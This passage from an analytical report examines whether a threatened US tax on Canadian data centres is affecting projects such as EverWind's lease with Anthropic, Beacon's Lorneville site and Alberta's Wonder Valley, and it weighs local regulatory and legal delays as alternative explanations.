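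Financing is more sensitive, because a bank that lends to EverWind relies largely on Anthropic's rent for repayment and would want to know which company would owe a new US tax. EverWind and Anthropic had signed the lease by 16 October, five weeks before the threat, and its terms are not public. If the lease does not cover such a tax, the bank could ask them to amend it before lending. Even a short negotiation would be awkward for a project due to open in late 2027.

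Where a developer has no tenant yet, an American company could ask for a lease that lowers the rent or lets it leave if the United States taxes the centre. Either term would shift risk to the developer and raise its borrowing costs. Beacon is still looking for tenants at Lorneville and apparently in Alberta too. In July it announced plans for a campus in Alabama, according to Baxtel, so it could offer a worried tenant a site there instead. If a hyperscaler chose Alabama over Alberta in 2027, the threat might have contributed, but Beacon was expanding into the United States before Trump made it.

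Anthropic's next lease may show whether the threat is affecting where it builds. BetaKit reported in September that the company was considering Alberta for its Canadian expansion. It could still sign a lease there and rely on lobbying to deal with the tax, or it could look first at American sites until the tax plan is clearer.

The threat could also speed up some projects. New taxes often exempt work already under way, so a company that expected such an exemption would have a reason to start construction early. A rise in construction starts in early 2027 therefore would not show that companies had ignored Trump.

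By early December, there was no public report of a company delaying, cancelling or moving a Canadian data centre because of the threat. Only two weeks had passed, so the lack of reports is weak evidence that the threat had no effect.

Several projects also faced other causes of delay. In November 2025, Lorneville's developers hoped to start building within 12 months if they got approval, and to open in 2028. A year later the centre was still a proposal, and Beacon had commissioned a study of the tax revenue it could bring, according to Global News' *Proposed Saint John data centre could generate tax windfall, critics unconvinced*. Residents had challenged the site's rezoning in court and asked the federal government for its own assessment. In Alberta, the Sturgeon Lake Cree Nation asked in October for two more judicial reviews of provincial decisions on Wonder Valley.

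New Brunswick then added another obstacle. On 24 November, the day Alberta and Nova Scotia answered Trump, *New Brunswick to put proposed data centres through five-point test* (Kervin, 2026) reported that the test would apply to projects already under review as well as new ones. The province also planned to change the law to gain more control over electricity deals. If Lorneville misses its 2028 opening, these local obstacles will be a likelier explanation than a tax that does not exist. A project that stopped even though it had its permits, power and tenant would be a stronger sign that the threat had worked.
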